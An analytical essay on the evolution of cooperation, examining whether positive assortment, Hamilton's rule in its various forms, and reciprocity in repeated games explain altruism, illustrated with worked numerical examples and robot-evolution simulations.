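For example, if r is 1/2 and a tenth of the population cooperates, cooperators meet another cooperator 55% of the time and defectors meet one 5% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.65 on average and defectors earn 0.15.

Interaction between kin matches cooperators with other cooperators. A sibling's gene is a copy of the same parental gene half the time, and is otherwise in effect a random draw from the population. But the calculation does not depend on ancestry, and Cohen and colleagues mention population structure and active choice of partners as other possible causes of this matching.

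Groups can produce the difference if their membership varies more than it would by chance. Suppose half the groups contain eight cooperators and two defectors, and the other half contain two cooperators and eight defectors. Most cooperators are then in the mostly cooperative groups, so eC is 5.8 and eD is 3.2. In the public goods game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, but across the population cooperators average 1.04 and defectors 0.96. If instead half the groups have three cooperators and one defector, and half have one cooperator and three defectors, membership varies only as much as it would by chance. eC and eD are then both 1.5, and strong altruism declines.

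In networks, cooperators receive more help than defectors because offspring settle next to their parents. If ten cooperators sit in an unbroken row on a ring of 100 individuals and each helps both neighbours, a cooperator has an average of 1.8 cooperating neighbours and a defector has 0.02. With the usual benefit b and cost c, the average payoff is 3.4 for cooperators and 0.07 for defectors.

That large lead does not determine whether the row grows or shrinks, because the row can change only at its ends. The cooperator at the end earns 1 and the defector beside it earns 3. Under birth–death updating, the offspring of either can replace the other, and the defector reproduces more often, so the row tends to shrink. Under death–birth updating, if the end cooperator dies, a cooperator earning 4 competes with a defector earning 3 for its place. If the defector beside it dies, a cooperator earning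 1 competes with a defector earning 0. The cooperator has the higher payoff in both cases, so the row tends to grow.

The two update rules start with the same eC and eD but lead in opposite directions, so Fletcher and Doebeli's comparison of average payoffs works unchanged only if everyone competes with everyone else to reproduce. When competition is local, b and c have to be measured in offspring, after subtracting the places that helped neighbours take from the helper's lineage. Ohtsuki and colleagues' network rule already does this. It can be written b/k > c, and they interpreted 1/k as a "social relatedness".

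Assortment can also arise after individuals interact. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, individuals meet at random, play the donation game and may then copy someone's behaviour before they reproduce. They copy their partner with probability α and otherwise a random member of the population. A defector who has just received help may therefore become a cooperator before reproducing, so that the benefit increases a cooperator's reproduction. If an attempt to copy succeeds with probability T for both behaviours, cooperation spreads when b·αT/(1 − T) > c. When α and T are both 1/2, the factor multiplying b is 1/2, the same as for siblings.

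In the same model, cooperation can spread from rarity even when α is 0, provided that individuals adopt it more readily than defection and its cost is low enough. This condition does not depend on b, because cooperation spreads here by being easier to pass on, and help plays no part.

Pepper and Smuts (2000), in *A mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin*, describe how cooperators can end up together without kinship or recognition, through what they call environmental feedback. It requires only that a trait affects the quality of the local environment and that individuals are more likely to leave poor places than good ones. In their simulation of feeding restraint, groups of mostly restrained feeders tend to stay together because their food lasts, while groups of mostly greedy feeders run out of food and disperse. Greedy feeders still do better than restrained ones on the same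 patch, but they spend less time on good patches.

In later simulations, Pepper found that this process sometimes makes unrelated neighbours as genetically similar as close relatives. It can also separate individuals of the same type, which favours spite, meaning harm to others at a cost to oneself. Pepper expects environmental feedback to favour any social trait that is already common, so it may protect cooperation better than it starts it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in an Ecological Context*, an adaptation of the original model that covers alarm calls as well as feeding, predicts that whether an altruistic trait takes over a mixed population depends heavily on the spatial structure of the environment.

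### How relatedness came to include behaviour

The r in rb > c began as a measure of shared descent in Hamilton's papers of 1963 and 1964, and theorists later widened it twice. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes this early measure as a rough one, which Hamilton improved in 1970 with the help of an equation by George Price. In its simplest form, Price's equation says that a gene becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with fitness, meaning that its carriers tend to have higher fitness than other individuals. Hamilton's new measure was

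r = Cov(GA, GO)/Var(GA)

GA is 1 if the actor carries the gene for helping and 0 if it does not, and GO is the average of this value among the others it interacts with. The coefficient r is the share of carriers among those a carrier meets, minus the share of carriers among those a non-carrier meets. If individuals are paired with their own type with some probability and at random otherwise, r equals that probability.

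Relatives score high on this measure, but so does anyone else who resembles their partners. Hamilton wrote in 1975, in a passage that Frank quotes, that "kinship should be considered just one way of getting positive regression". He imagined altruists who settle near other altruists, which might happen because they are relatives who never parted, because they recognise one another, or because the gene for altruism also affects which habitat they prefer. Hamilton thought the cause made no difference to whether altruism would spread. He described group selection in the same terms. When groups with many altruists split most often, the groups become more different from one another, and altruists are more often among other altruists.

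Hamilton's measure still compares genotypes with genotypes, so it assumes that carrying the gene and helping go together. David Queller removed that assumption in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985). Let PA be 1 if the actor helps and 0 if it does not, and let PO be the average behaviour of those it interacts with. If costs and benefits simply add up, the actor's fitness is a constant minus c·PA plus b·PO. Putting this into Price's equation, the gene spreads if

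b·Cov(GA, PO) > c·Cov(GA, PA)

Dividing by the covariance on the right gives Hamilton's rule with a new r:

r = Cov(GA, PO)/Cov(GA, PA)

This r is the extra help that carriers receive divided by the extra help they give, so it no longer includes the partner's genotype. The rule needs a further term when two cooperators who meet each gain more or less than b − c.

In the earlier example of discriminators and defectors, with records known 80% of the time, partners meet at random, so Hamilton's r is 0 and his rule wrongly predicts that discriminators will decline. A discriminator receives four more helpful acts than a defector and gives six more, so Queller's r is 4/6, well above the 1/3 required for discriminators to increase. Fletcher and Zwick showed that Queller's version of the rule also applies to tit-for-tat in repeated games.

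Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, also reads the ratio as comparing the actor's genes when its partner helps with the actor's genes when the actor itself helps. In the example, discriminators are half the population but receive five out of every six acts of help, so their share of help received exceeds their share of the population by 1/3. They give all the help, so their share of help given exceeds their share of the population by 1/2. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 again gives 2/3.

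The meaning of b has also changed, from the benefit an actor gives to others in Hamilton's inclusive fitness to the benefit the actor receives from them in Queller's 1985 version, as Fletcher and Zwick interpret it. Within one population the two methods usually agree, since every benefit one individual gives is received by another. Fletcher and Doebeli treat them as two ways of counting benefits and warn against counting the same benefit both when it is given and when it is received.

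### Helpers that never help their own allele

If the partner's genotype doesn't matter, costly help should be able to spread even when no helper ever helps another carrier of its own gene. This conflicts with Kevin Foster and colleagues' claim that altruism can evolve only if the altruist and the recipient are genetically related. Fletcher, Zwick and colleagues (2006) dispute that claim in *What's wrong with inclusive fitness?* Fletcher and Doebeli devised a thought experiment to test the point.

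They imagine bacteria that can make an enzyme that helps their neighbours but lowers their own fitness. Allele A at one place in the genome, or allele B at another, switches on production, while the alternatives, a and b, do nothing. Bacteria with both A and B die, perhaps because they make too much of a toxic by-product. This leaves two kinds of helper, Ab and aB, and one kind of defector, ab. An experimenter pairs every Ab with an aB and every ab with another ab, and each pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma.

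With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, every helper earns 2 and every defector earns 0. Both A and B spread until no defectors remain, even though carriers of A never help each other and neither do carriers of B.

Carriers of allele A never meet each other. If each kind of helper makes up a tenth of the population, one in nine non-carriers meets a carrier, so Hamilton's r for A is −1/9 and A should decline. Queller's r is 1, because carriers of A receive exactly as much extra help as they give.

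In the suicidal variant, a bacterium has to burst to release the enzyme. An allele that always made its carriers burst would leave no descendants, so carriers of A or B burst with probability s before they reproduce. A carrier benefits if it survives and its partner bursts, which gives an expected payoff of s(1 − s)b. Fletcher and Doebeli conclude that suicidal help spreads if this payoff exceeds what defectors earn in their pairs. The payoff is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals b/4. If defectors earn 1, b must exceed 4 for suicidal help to spread.

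Under this formula, a carrier that survives alongside a surviving partner earns nothing. If it instead earns the defector's baseline of 1, and a carrier that receives help earns 1 + b, the condition becomes (1 − s)b > 1. At s = 1/2, any b above 2 meets this condition.

In the suicidal variant, the genotype for helping has to be associated with receiving help, even though the individuals that benefit are not the ones that helped. If both bacteria in a pair burst, neither survives to benefit, so the help is useful only to a carrier that has not helped. Bourrat (2015) describes Fletcher and Doebeli's account as based on positive assortment of phenotypes, which fits the first version of the experiment, where helpers meet helpers, but not the suicidal one.

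The experiment shows that an allele for costly help can spread without directing any help to copies of itself, but some kind of genetic similarity may still be necessary. Queller allows an individual's genetic score for a trait to combine several genes. If A and B both count as 1, every helper has a partner with the same score, and Hamilton's own r becomes 1. Similarly, Queller says that two separate genes producing the same "greenbeard" label could work as well as one. He proposes the name "kind selection" for cases where a shared trait matters rather than shared ancestry.

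Cooperation between species is harder to redescribe in this way. In a lichen, an alga supplies carbon and a fungus supplies nitrogen, through different genes. Fletcher and Zwick give each species its own version of Queller's rule, which weighs that species' cost against the benefit the other species provides. Helpers can gain even when their help costs them more than it benefits the other species. In *Theories and Models of the Evolution of Altruism*, Fletcher describes a simulation in which one species provides a benefit of 1.5 at a cost of 2, and the other provides a benefit of 5. The first species' helpers gain if their r, measured against the behaviour of the other species, is above 2/5.

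Fletcher and Doebeli admit that their setup is very artificial. It also depends on an experimenter who can tell helpers from defectors without error. A bacterium that got itself paired with a helper and then made no enzyme would earn 3 instead of 2, and its descendants would spread. Any natural substitute for the experimenter would have to keep such cheats out. Fletcher and Doebeli accept that their condition does not specify what produces the assortment, and they regard finding those mechanisms as the real problem of altruism.

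The source of assortment also affects what kind of cooperation can evolve. Common ancestry normally makes relatives similar to the same degree across the whole genome, so many genes can benefit from the same helpful act and build on one another's effects. Matching on a single trait does not create this shared benefit for genes elsewhere in the genome. Queller therefore expects kinship to support complex cooperation, such as that of social insects, and greenbeards to support only simple forms.

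## Whether the assortment condition explains cooperation or restates it

One can object that nothing could violate Fletcher and Doebeli's condition. By definition, a trait spreads by natural selection when its carriers leave more offspring on average than non-carriers. If only social behaviour affects fitness, any difference between the two types comes from their own behaviour or from how others treat them. Costly help by definition lowers the helper's own fitness, so if helpers still spread, they must benefit more from others' behaviour than non-helpers do, by enough to make up for the loss. An apparent exception would mean only that the help was not costly or that the fitness effects were miscounted.

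Fletcher and Doebeli do not deny this. They call their requirement "a basic principle of natural selection" that holds whichever theory one prefers. But they use the word "mechanism" in two ways. In one passage they call assortment "the basic mechanism by which altruism can evolve", and in others they treat it as an open question which biological mechanisms generate assortment. The first use makes assortment a cause that kin selection, reciprocity and networks share, while the second makes it a shared result, and Nowak and his colleagues already accept that it is one.

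### What the condition is good for

Although the assortment condition cannot fail, researchers can still use it to decide what to look for. Fletcher and Doebeli's candidate mechanisms include limited dispersal, kin recognition and conditional help, and they cite a model in which individuals leave partners who are not cooperative enough. These are causes in the ordinary sense, because an experimenter could remove one and see whether cooperation declined.

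The condition also helps separate causes from ways of counting fitness. Counting benefits as given or as received gives the same totals, so switching methods cannot reveal a new cause. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that people could fully understand the evolution of cooperation without the concepts of kin and group selection.

These uses are real, but they don't establish that assortment is the common cause. Fletcher and Doebeli concede that their division of fitness into effects of self and effects of others is one more method of counting. If kin selection is dispensable because another method gives the same answer, their method is dispensable for the same reason.

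### When benefits do not simply add up

Counting helpful acts is enough to compare two types only if each act is worth the same to every recipient. In Axelrod's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation raises a defector's payoff by 4, from 1 to 5, but a cooperator's by only 3, from 0 to 3. Fletcher and Zwick represent this difference as a deduction for mutual cooperation, d = −1, alongside a benefit b = 4 and a cost c = 1. Axelrod told them that he chose such payoffs so that his tournament results would not depend on benefits being additive.

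Queller's fuller equation includes the extra term:

b·Cov(GA, PO) + d·Cov(GA, PA·PO) > c·Cov(GA, PA)

The product PA·PO is 1 when both partners cooperate and 0 otherwise. A positive d means mutual cooperation brings a bonus, and a negative d means diminishing returns.

Suppose that cooperators always cooperate, and that pairs are matched by type with probability r and otherwise at random. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, dividing by the covariance on the right gives

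rb + [r + (1 − r)x]d > c

The expression in brackets is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. It rises with x even when r stays the same. With Axelrod's payoffs and r = 0.4, the condition becomes 1.6 − (0.4 + 0.6x) > 1, or x < 1/3. Cooperators therefore increase when they make up less than a third of the population and decrease when they make up more. Yet whatever their share of the population, cooperators receive 0.4 more helpful acts per encounter than defectors.

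Changing d can also reverse the outcome while b, c and r stay fixed. With b = 4, c = 1 and r = 0.3, whatever the initial share of cooperators, they spread if d is 0 and decline if d is −1. A positive d, meaning a bonus for mutual cooperation, can make the outcome depend on how common cooperators already are. With the same b and c, if d is 0.5 and r is 0.2, cooperators spread only once they exceed a quarter of the population.

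Fletcher and Doebeli's condition remains true if we count a helpful act as worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector, or if we add the deduction to the cooperator's cost. But in either case, the number of helpful acts received no longer determines which type will spread.

### The general form of Hamilton's rule

Biologists have had much the same argument about Hamilton's rule. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that the rule "almost never holds", and Andy Gardner and colleagues answered that this was "simply incorrect". *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha 2015) shows that both statements are true because the two sides meant different versions of the rule.

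In what Birch and Okasha call the special version, b and c are the payoffs of a particular game. The rule is then exact if payoffs add up, but can fail otherwise. In the general version, which is always true, b and c come from a regression, the linear equation that best predicts each individual's fitness from its own genes and its partner's. The slope for the partner's genes is b, and the slope for the individual's own genes, with the sign reversed, is c. Kin selection theorists most often use a third, approximate version, which assumes weak selection and genes whose effects add up.

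Fitting the general version to Axelrod's game with r = 0.4 gives these values.

| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.67 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| 33.3% | 3.57 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 3.41 | 1.59 | −0.22 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.67 | −0.34 |

The last column matches the cooperators' actual lead in every row. But the game's payoffs are the same throughout, and b and c change only because a linear equation has no term for d, so the regression spreads d's effect over them. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that this procedure gives no new predictions, since a researcher must already know how the trait's frequency changed to run the regression.

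Birch and Okasha accept that the general version predicts poorly. A trait can satisfy it when rare and violate it when common, as in the table. In some models, raising relatedness also raises the ratio of cost to benefit, making cooperation less likely to evolve. They reply that a principle can explain without predicting, for example by showing what otherwise unrelated models have in common. The same defence would work equally well for the assortment condition. It gives less support to claims about causes, because a regression slope need not measure an action's effect.

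In the first row of the table, the fitted cost is 1.33, which differs from the cost an experimenter would find by changing individuals' behavior. A randomly chosen defector made to cooperate would lose 1 against a defecting partner and 2 against a cooperating one. Since a defector's partner cooperates 6% of the time, the average loss is 1.06. The corresponding loss is 1.46 for an individual that already cooperates, and the average over the whole population is 1.1. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compared the cost in a hypothetical experiment with the regression cost in a simple model and also found that the two differ.

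### Van Veelen's complaint and the replies

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has objected for years that a rule refitted to each case is not one rule. *A rule is not a rule if it changes* (2011), a reply to James Marshall, grants that Queller's rule covers every game with two players and two strategies. But Marshall's extension to three players is correct for only a small subset of games, and other subsets would need other rules. The single number r is not enough in general, because predictions for groups of n individuals require n − 1 numbers to describe who is grouped with whom.

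In groups of three, cooperation can spread in one population and die out in another even though r is the same in both. Suppose that cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 1, and that having two cooperating partners raises it by 6, while having fewer adds nothing. Cooperators are rare, so defectors earn almost nothing on average. In one population, every cooperator has exactly one cooperating partner. In another, half the cooperators have two and half have none. Cooperators average one cooperating partner in both populations, so r is 1/2 in each. Cooperators in the first earn −1 and die out. In the second, half earn 5 and half earn −1, for an average of 2, so they spread.

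Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, adds that the regression version need not give a unique answer. A researcher can include only siblings in the regression, or both siblings and cousins, and the two choices can give different costs and benefits even though both resulting rules are true. A researcher can instead define costs and benefits by changing one individual's action and comparing fitness before and after, but a rule built this way can fail. In one of van Veelen's examples, extra cooperators bring diminishing returns, and selection holds the population at 47.3% cooperators. At that point rb − c = 0.113, so the rule wrongly predicts that cooperation will increase.

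Van Veelen (2025) shows in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that every regression model with a constant and the individual's own genes has a correct version of the rule, however badly the model describes the biology. Van Veelen simulated a trait whose effect on fitness depended only on the square of a genetic score. Fitting a straight line gave a slope of 0.984 when the true linear effect was zero, but the equation for evolutionary change still held exactly.

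One of these always-correct rules ignores social partners. It regresses fitness on the individual's own genes alone and predicts that a trait spreads if the slope is positive. In Axelrod's game above, the slope would be 0.14 at 10% cooperators and −0.22 at 70%, correctly predicting that cooperation spreads in the first case and declines in the second. Nobody would explain a social trait this way, because the slope mixes what helpers lose by helping with what they gain from being helped. So always being right cannot be the reason for preferring Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen's criterion is that the quantities a rule treats as constants should stay constant as the population changes. In Axelrod's game, Queller's fuller equation meets this criterion, because b, c and d remain 4, 1 and −1 whatever the share of cooperators, but the two-term rule does not.

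The replies have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. A reviewer's comment published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule* stresses that the older regression rule was already completely general, and that the new generality lies in the choice of regression models. Allen observes that van Veelen's version does not predict the outcome of selection either. Its advantage is that its terms can describe the interaction meaningfully.

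In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend the older approach, mainly against a different group of critics. They say they assume a causal relationship between social behaviour and reproduction and use regression to model it, rather than inferring causes from the regression. That answers the charge of confusing correlation with causation, provided the assumed relationship has support from outside the regression.

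Their example is offspring that may leave their birthplace. An offspring that leaves dies on the way with probability μ, but it frees a place for which its relatives can compete. If a share z of offspring leave, selection favours more dispersal when

r(1 − z)/(1 − μz) > μ

With μ = 0.2, r must exceed 0.36 if half of the offspring leave and 0.84 if 80% leave. The costs and benefits change with the population here too, but the life cycle determines in advance how they change. A varying coefficient is therefore not a defect when the model predicts how it varies.

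Van Veelen's argument also bears on an exchange that followed Fletcher and Doebeli's paper. The title of their 2010 invited reply to Bijma and Aanen, as given in Fletcher's publication list, *Research*, calls assortment "a more fundamental explanation" of altruism than inclusive fitness or multilevel selection. The assortment condition needs fewer assumptions than a theory that requires shared ancestry or competing groups. But *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the regression form of Hamilton's rule covers all natural selection, even where r is 0, so generality alone cannot make assortment more fundamental than inclusive fitness. Fletcher and Doebeli would need to show that their terms correspond more closely to causes. They have a good case for the bacteria in their thought experiment, because it is easier to say that each helper receives help than to trace the same result through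 effects on relatives.

### Assortment without an advantage

*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes positive assortment as sufficient for cooperation to be stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though not in every two-player game. Even in the donation game, assortment has to be strong enough, and the outcome also depends on who competes with whom.

The earlier example of uneven groups, where half the groups have eight cooperators out of ten and half have two, can show this. The payoffs are the same, but each individual now also has a baseline fitness of 1.

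| | Mostly cooperative group | Mostly defecting group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before selection | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share of all offspring | 19.2 of 26 | 1.2 of 14 | 20.4 of 40 |
| Cooperators afterwards, if all offspring compete together | – | – | 51% |
| Cooperators afterwards, if each group fills its own ten places | 74% | 9% | 41% |

The help each type receives does not differ between the last two rows. The cooperative groups supply most of the next generation when all offspring compete together. If each group can fill only ten places, these groups gain nothing from producing more offspring, and defectors become more common within every group.

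Networks give a subtler version of the same problem, because clusters form under both death–birth and birth–death updating, but only death–birth can favour cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain why by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete directly. Under death–birth updating, the two are neighbours of the same empty site. When selection is weak, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, so its average payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck.

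Under birth–death updating, the relevant competition is between a cooperator and a neighbouring defector. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also neighbours the cooperator it is competing with. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by its full cost, ck. On a square grid with b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator's payoff advantage is 1 under death–birth updating and −4 under birth–death. Raising b to 50 increases the first figure to 46 and leaves the second at −4.

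A third rule, imitation, falls in between. A randomly chosen individual either copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy, so it competes with its neighbours for its own place. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that cooperation then requires b/c > k + 2. On the same grid, a benefit of 5 is enough under death–birth updating but not under imitation.

Defenders of the assortment account can reply that relatedness has to be measured against an individual's competitors rather than the whole population. This works in both examples. Inside each group of ten, a cooperator has one fewer cooperating partner than the defectors it competes with. On the network, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its direct competitor under death–birth updating, and the same number under birth–death. Multiplying this difference by b and subtracting ck gives the right answer under both updating rules.

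This reply is substantive because the life cycle or update rule determines who competes with whom before anyone knows which type will win. But it also requires accepting that assortment across the population does not guarantee success. The scale of competition is a separate cause, which counting helpful acts does not capture.

### A version of the claim that could fail

The reduction claim has content only if it makes predictions that could be wrong. To test it, researchers would calculate the assortment from what supposedly produces it: who meets whom, what they know about each other and how they respond. They would also measure b, c and any d by changing individual actions, and identify the competitors, all before seeing which type spreads. The same values should then predict the outcome at mixtures of types not yet observed.

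Some versions of Hamilton's rule can pass this kind of test. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports an experiment with evolving robots in which costs and benefits were additive, but selection was not weak and genes altered one another's effects. Hamilton's original 1964 rule still accurately predicted when altruism would evolve.

Successful predictions would support the condition, but to test whether a mechanism works by producing assortment, researchers would also have to remove the extra help that cooperators receive without changing the costs, the benefits or anything else about the mechanism. If cooperation still spread, the mechanism would not have been working through assortment.

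The earlier example of discriminators and defectors passes the test, because hiding everyone's record makes the discriminators do worse than the defectors without changing the value of help or who meets whom. A case in the model of Cohen and colleagues fails it. Cooperation can spread in that case because individuals adopt it more readily than defection, and it would keep spreading even if all the help went to random recipients. Anyone who claims that every mechanism works through assortment has to explain why this one does not count.

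## Whether reciprocity in repeated games is a form of assortment

Tit-for-tat can spread when partners meet at random, so only the help version of the reduction claim could cover it. Fletcher and Zwick use a small worked case to argue that this version does, but the same case also gives a good reason to doubt that.

### Ten rounds counted act by act

The model's population consists of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors. Pairs form at random and stay together for ten rounds. In each round, every player has a baseline payoff of 1, and helping reduces the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns 40 with another tit-for-tat player and 9 with a defector. A defector earns 14 with a tit-for-tat player and 10 with another defector.

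| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 40 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round and earn 4 a round. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player helps only in the first round, losing 1 from its baseline of 10 and ending with 9. The defector gains 4 from that help and ends with 14.

Let Q be the share of tit-for-tat players. On average, a tit-for-tat player receives 10Q helpful acts and a defector receives Q, a difference of 9Q. A tit-for-tat player gives ten acts to a partner of its own type and one to a defector, which averages 1 + 9Q, and defectors give none. Queller's r, the extra help received divided by the extra help given, is therefore

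r = 9Q/(1 + 9Q)

Tit-for-tat grows if rb > c, which here means 36Q > 1 + 9Q, or Q > 1/27. This is the same critical share as from the earlier reciprocity formula with w = 0.9, for an average of ten rounds. Using Hamilton's r, which is 0 at every mixture, would wrongly predict that tit-for-tat always declines.

Unlike the r between siblings, this r depends on the mix of strategies in the population. It is close to 0 when reciprocators are very rare, 0.47 when they are a tenth of the population and 0.82 when they are half.

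### Ten rounds counted as one interaction

Fletcher and Zwick then imagine an observer who sees only who met whom and how each player fared by the end. To this observer, each pair had one interaction with a baseline of 10, a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. Those figures predict 13 for two cooperators, who in fact earn 40, so the observer adds a bonus for mutual cooperation of d = 27. Partners met at random, so r is 0, and Queller's non-additive equation reduces to

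27Q > 1

The threshold is again 1/27, but here it doesn't depend on assortment. The game is also now a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff while a lone cooperator still gets the lowest.

Both calculations are correct, which is a problem for the claim that reciprocity simply is assortment. Whether tit-for-tat benefits from assortment or from synergy seems to depend on whether we count ten rounds as ten interactions or as one. Van Veelen's criterion, that a rule's constants should stay constant as the population changes, even supports counting them as one. In that description, b, c and d remain 4, 1 and 27 at every mixture, whereas r in the ten-interaction description changes with Q.

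But the bonus of 27 is only the total from nine further rounds of mutual help, each worth b − c = 3 to each player. It would be 12 in a five-round game, and 36 in a ten-round game with a benefit of 5. Someone who counts individual acts can calculate these figures from the rules of tit-for-tat, but someone who observes only whole games has to measure the bonus separately for each version of the game.

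An experiment could also distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose that tit-for-tat players keep making the same decisions, but the benefit of each act goes to a random member of the population instead of the partner. Pairing is still random, and each act still costs 1 and provides 4. Tit-for-tat players now receive no more help than defectors and still give 1 + 9Q more, so they decline at every mixture. The observer of whole games would see the bonus of 27 become a penalty of 9, but would not know why.

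Reciprocity consists of separate helpful acts that an experimenter could redirect to someone else, unlike the bonus two hunters get from catching prey that neither could catch alone. The help version of the reduction claim therefore needs a unit of help, and the natural one is the smallest act that lowers the giver's immediate payoff, benefits someone else and could have gone to another recipient. If help is counted in this unit, tit-for-tat depends on assortment.

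One of Fletcher and Zwick's simulations contains both sources of advantage. Members of two species meet in random pairs for 100 rounds. In one species, 1% help unconditionally at a cost of 1 a round and the rest defect. In the other, half play tit-for-tat, giving a benefit of 2.2 a round at a cost of 0.1, and half defect. The unconditional helpers receive more help than the defectors of their own species, even though they do not discriminate, because tit-for-tat partners keep helping them but stop helping defectors after the first round. This extra help lets them spread as long as tit-for-tat players make up more than about 46% of the other species.

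The tit-for-tat players get no such advantage, because unconditional helpers treat every partner alike. Tit-for-tat players spread because each round of mutual cooperation gives them a bonus of 1.3, far more than their cost. Cooperation takes over in both species, but assortment in help received explains this in only one of them.

### Combining relatedness with responsiveness

Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, accept that relatedness and reciprocity can both be sources of assortment. But they argue, against Fletcher and Doebeli, that the two have distinct effects, which a single index of assortment does not easily capture.

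In their model, each individual is inclined either to cooperate or to defect. In each round it copies its partner's last action with probability ρ, its responsiveness, and otherwise follows its inclination. The game lasts a very large number of rounds. Two individuals inclined to cooperate always help each other, and two inclined to defect never do. In a mixed pair, the one inclined to cooperate helps in a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of rounds and the other in a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 0.5, these fractions are two thirds and one third.

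Suppose also that individuals meet their own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise. The cooperators' lead is then

r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bρ − c)/(1 + ρ)

which is positive when

b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ)

The threshold ratio of benefit to cost is 1/r without responsiveness, which is Hamilton's rule, and 1/ρ without relatedness. With r = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 4 for relatedness alone, 2 for responsiveness alone, and 1.5 for both together. If r and ρ added up, it would be 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.33.

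Counting helpful acts explains the difference.

| Cooperators compared with defectors | r = 0.25, ρ = 0 | r = 0, ρ = 0.5 | r = 0.25, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help received per round | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Extra help given per round | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Received divided by given | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Required b/c | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Responsiveness matters only in pairs of a cooperator and a defector, where it leads the defector to help more and lets the cooperator help less. Two cooperators would help each other anyway. Relatedness makes mixed pairs less common, so responsiveness matters less as relatedness rises.

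The third row of the table is Queller's r, which in this model always equals (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ). Van Cleve and Akçay's condition is therefore a particular case of the help version of the assortment condition. The condition gives a reason not to add relatedness and reciprocity together, as they say Queller did in 2011, but it doesn't give a reason to reject the claim that both work through extra help received.

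They are right, though, that a single index hides information. A population with r = 0.5 and no responsiveness has the same index and the same threshold, 2, as one with ρ = 0.5 and no relatedness. Raising r by 0.25 lowers the threshold to 1.33 in the first population but only to 1.5 in the second, a difference that can't be predicted from the index alone. Higher relatedness can also weaken selection for retaliating against a defector, as it did in an earlier model by Marshall and Rowe that Van Cleve and Akçay discuss. Marshall later traced this effect to diminishing returns from mutual cooperation.

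The simple formula also assumes that defectors are as responsive as cooperators, which is why the cooperators' share of the population does not appear in it. Van Cleve and Akçay's fuller condition allows the two types to differ. Suppose only cooperators respond, with ρ = 0.5, and pairing is random. The benefit must then exceed three times the cost when cooperators are half the population, and eleven times the cost when they are a tenth. As their share approaches zero, no benefit is large enough. The simple formula therefore gives the effect of responsiveness once everyone has it, but does not explain how a population of unresponsive defectors would acquire it.

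### Why reciprocity seldom gets started

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated populations of 100 robots in which responsiveness had to evolve. The robots foraged in pairs in an arena one metre square, and a neural network with 182 connection weights controlled each one. Now and then a robot got stuck and could not feed. It could break free on its own, but it did so five times faster if its partner came close and waited. The partner lost foraging time by doing so. Stuck robots changed colour, so their partners could easily see they needed help.

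When each robot was paired with its clone, helping rose to high levels. When partners were unrelated, robots helped less often than they would have by chance, because they avoided stuck partners. André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory neuron that registered how often their current partner had helped them. In ten runs of 2,000 generations each, the robots still hardly ever helped, and what they remembered did not affect their behavior.

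The networks were capable of reciprocity. André and Nolfi bred an efficient reciprocator by rewarding robots for helping when the memory neuron was active and penalising them for helping when it was not. When paired with a selfish robot, the reciprocator earned 147, compared with 152 for another selfish robot. When paired with a reciprocator, it earned 173, compared with 160 for a selfish robot. Reciprocators therefore had the advantage, and could spread, once they made up a little over a quarter of the population. When the researchers added about one ready-made reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

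Unaided evolution could not produce a reciprocator. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating genotypes, selecting them to be as similar as possible to a selfish genotype, and even the closest differed from it in 15 places. Partly formed reciprocators did badly. Some were so drawn to their partners that they neglected to feed, and others collided with them and could not get away.

Clones avoid this problem because a robot with a first, clumsy tendency to help has a partner with the same tendency, so selection can improve the behaviour step by step. Among strangers, a slightly better reciprocator gains nothing until enough others reciprocate. Likewise, the formula for tit-for-tat, 9Q/(1 + 9Q), equals 0 when Q is 0. Relatedness and reciprocity both produce assortment in help received, but only relatedness does so for the first helper.

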